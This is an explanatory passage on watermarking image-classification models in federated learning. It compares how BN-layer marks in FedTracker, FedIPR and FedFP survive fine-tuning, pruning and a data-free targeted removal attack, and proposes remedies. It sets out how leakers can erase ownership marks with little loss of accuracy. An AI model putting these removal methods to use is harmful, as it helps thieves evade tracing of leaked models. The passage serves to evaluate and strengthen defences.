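A white-box mark can identify colluders only if it survives the changes they make to the model before releasing it. A buyer may also retrain a leaked model on its own data, or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, without trying to affect the mark. Other changes are deliberate attempts to erase the mark, and a scheme that withstands ordinary retraining can still fail against them.

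### Ordinary changes to a leaked model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually in small steps and often on new data. BN marks are reputed to survive it. According to Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, this is because the averages and spreads of the numbers passing through the BN layers stay much the same, so the scale parameters need little adjustment. Small adjustments also don't change the bits. In the earlier three-parameter example, the embedding raised t to 1. If fine-tuning then moves each parameter by up to 0.2, t changes by at most 0.8, and the examiner still reads a 1.

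Pruning sets some of a model's parameters to zero, usually those with the smallest absolute values. Most of these are ordinary weights, not BN scale parameters. A convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has about 2.4 million weights, but the BN layer after it has only 512 scale parameters. Scale parameters normally start at 1, far above the size of a typical weight, so pruning by size removes few of them. Those it does remove were close to zero and contributed little to t. Removing whole channels makes the examiner's job harder, because it shortens the list γ and the examiner has to work out which entries are missing.

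It is unconfirmed how well FedFP withstands fine-tuning or pruning. Jiang and colleagues give no training lengths, pruning rates or bit accuracies for it. It is also unconfirmed whether Luo and colleagues fine-tuned or pruned merged models as well as single copies.

*FedMLC*, a similar scheme, claims that its mark resists fine-tuning, pruning and quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision. *FedIPR*, another similar scheme, reports that its marks in the scale parameters also persist when the federation itself alters the updates, for example by adding noise to protect clients' privacy.

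The most relevant test for FedFP would combine collusion with these changes. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues ran such a test on BlackCATT, their black-box scheme. They averaged the colluders' models, pruned the result and retrained it for five passes over all the colluders' data. Heavier pruning let more coalitions escape but lowered the model's accuracy. Larger coalitions were harder to catch and had more data for retraining. The examiner was still likely to name at least one colluder in coalitions of up to three on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100. BN marks may respond differently, but larger coalitions attacking FedFP would also have more data for retraining.

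### An independent test of two BN schemes

In October 2026, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González published tests of FedTracker, which gives each client its own mark, and FedIPR, which puts all the clients' marks into one shared model. Each federation had 20 clients, and five of them, one at a time, tried to remove the mark. The table gives the averages for fine-tuning the whole model for 50 passes over one client's data, retraining only the BN layers on the same data, and a targeted removal that needs no training data.

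| Scheme, network and dataset | Measure | Before | Fine-tuning | BN layers only | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedTracker, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy | 89.59% | 79.68% | 86.48% | 87.62% |
| | Bit accuracy | 96.56% | 95.31% | 76.41% | 49.22% |
| FedTracker, ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Task accuracy | 73.67% | 73.61% | 66.88% | 72.46% |
| | Bit accuracy | 97.03% | 94.53% | 70.31% | 50.47% |
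| FedIPR, AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy | 89.94% | 75.08% | 83.80% | 88.17% |
| | Bit accuracy | 95.69% | 66.04% | 65.74% | 52.37% |
| FedIPR, ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Task accuracy | 71.74% | 45.65% | 61.25% | 70.03% |
| | Bit accuracy | 94.25% | 58.30% | 64.40% | 50.40% |

FedTracker's marks withstood fine-tuning well. On VGG16, fine-tuning lowered the task accuracy of the leaker's model by ten percentage points but erased almost none of the mark. FedIPR's marks survived much less well, although fine-tuning also lowered its models' accuracy by 15 and 26 points. Storing a mark in BN layers therefore doesn't guarantee that it will survive fine-tuning.

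Even FedTracker's low error rate might be too high for an anti-collusion code. On VGG16, the examiner misread 3.44% of the bits before anyone attacked the model. At that rate, if errors were independent, all 31 bits of a 31-bit block code would be correct only about a third of the time. After fine-tuning, this would fall to less than a quarter. FedTracker's similarity score can tolerate such errors, but they would be a problem for a code that needs an exact match. FedFP may embed its bits more accurately, or its code may allow for errors, but neither is confirmed.

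### A leaker who knows about the mark

Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak test of the mark because it spreads changes across the whole network. Members of the federation probably know that the mark is in the BN layers, and a client who knows this can focus on altering those layers.

Even a client who hadn't been told about the mark could find signs of it. In an unmarked network, scale parameters usually stay positive and fairly close to their starting values. As one approaches zero, the training signal through its channel fades, so the parameter rarely becomes negative. The extra loss that embeds a watermark can push it below zero. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González show that the resulting negative values make marked models easy to recognise under both schemes, even though the secret matrix hides the values of the bits.

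Retraining only the BN layers cut FedTracker's bit accuracy on VGG16 to 76.41%. A leaker acting alone would probably still be identified. With random 128-bit codewords, the leaker would match about 98 bits, and an innocent client would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching that many.

When two colluding clients with random codewords average their models, each client's codeword matches the one read from the merged model on about 75% of the bits. If retraining then damaged every bit at the VGG16 rate, the match would fall to about 63%, or 81 of 128 bits. In a federation of 200, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one innocent client would match at least that many bits. This is only an estimate, because retraining may damage some bits more than others, but it shows why success against collusion and retraining separately doesn't establish success against both together.

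The targeted removal was far more effective. It brought bit accuracy to between 49% and 53% in all four cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and lowered task accuracy by at most two percentage points. It works because the mark occupies a small part of the network that an attacker can separate from the rest and replace, while the other layers keep most of what the model has learned.

The method needs no training data, so a dishonest server or a client who joined without contributing any useful data could use it. It also remained usable when the clients' datasets differed greatly, but retraining on one client's data gave unpredictable results in that situation.

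Attackers who have suitable data can preserve even more accuracy. When Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used a client's own data to remove the mark, FedTracker's VGG16 model kept 89.46% task accuracy, almost the same as before the attack, while its bit accuracy was 52.97%. The real data brought back a little of the mark, most of all in FedIPR's AlexNet model, where bit accuracy was 59.10%.

Without the secret key, a thief normally can't check whether a mark is gone. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González argue that a method known to make reading the mark no better than guessing removes this uncertainty and its deterrent effect. They tested two schemes, with five attempts per model, and only on small-image classification. But the results were similar across three network designs, and the explanation doesn't depend on how either scheme encodes its bits.

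### What this means for FedFP

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González neither tested nor cited FedFP. They wanted to test FedMLC, which they consider comparable to FedTracker, but its code wasn't public and its designers didn't reply to their request. They also note that *ZK-Trace* takes its BN embedding from FedIPR, so a stronger tracing code can still be stored in a vulnerable place.

FedFP has the same dependence because it also stores its codewords in the BN layers. If removal makes every bit equally likely to read as 0 or 1, the bits contain no information about who leaked the model, whatever code is used. The examiner's conclusion would still depend on the code.

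With a Tardos code, every client's expected score would be zero, so the colluders would look like everyone else and almost certainly escape. With a block code, innocent clients could also be accused. In the 31-bit design with blocks of six, each client would fit a random reading with probability 1/64. An examiner who suspected everyone who fit would have about one suspect for every two leaks on average, usually an innocent one. Requiring the reading to match some group of up to five clients exactly would prevent nearly all of these accusations, because only about one random reading in 10,000 would match any group, but the colluders would still escape.

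FedFP's use of every BN layer could help against partial damage if each layer held the whole codeword. Suppose the examiner misreads 24% of the bits in each layer and takes a majority vote across 13 layers. If the errors in different layers are independent, the vote would be wrong for only about 2% of the bits. But if the bits read from each layer are random, the majority vote is also random, however many layers there are.

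Spreading the mark across more layers wouldn't make it much harder to remove either. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González applied the removal to every BN layer in the FedTracker models, so they didn't need to know which ones were marked. In ResNet18, only the last two BN layers were marked, but treating all of them reduced accuracy by just 1.2 percentage points. An attacker could do the same to FedFP without learning anything more about it.

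Replacing the BN layers might do more damage in FedFP if its skip connections made the rest of the network depend on the marked values. But Jiang and colleagues mention these connections only as a means of getting the mark into each layer, so there is no particular reason to expect this. FedFP's resistance to informed removal is doubtful until someone tests it directly.

### Tying the mark to the task

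As a remedy, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González propose avoiding parts of the network that an attacker can isolate and replace. The mark should instead be tied so closely to the task that removing it necessarily makes the model worse. They suggest two ways to do this but don't test either in the study.

One option is to write the mark directly into parameters that the task depends on. An attacker would then have to damage those parameters to erase the mark. But the server also disturbs them when it writes the mark, which would probably lower task accuracy for every client. Without examples of the task, the server would have trouble limiting that loss. Clients would also keep adjusting the same parameters during training, which could cause more bits to be misread. That would be a particular problem for a block code, which tolerates fewer reading errors as the coalition grows.

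The other approach leaves the most important parameters alone and hides which of the remaining ones hold the mark. One technique is wet paper coding, which lets the server choose which parameters to change without having to tell the examiner. This should reduce the model's task performance less, but colluders could still find many of the changed parameters by comparing their copies.

Custom normalization layers might also help. Ordinary BN layers store running statistics that an attacker without data can use, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González expect custom layers to be harder for such an attacker to deal with. However, the colluding clients FedFP is meant to catch usually have data, so this would be a weaker defence against them.
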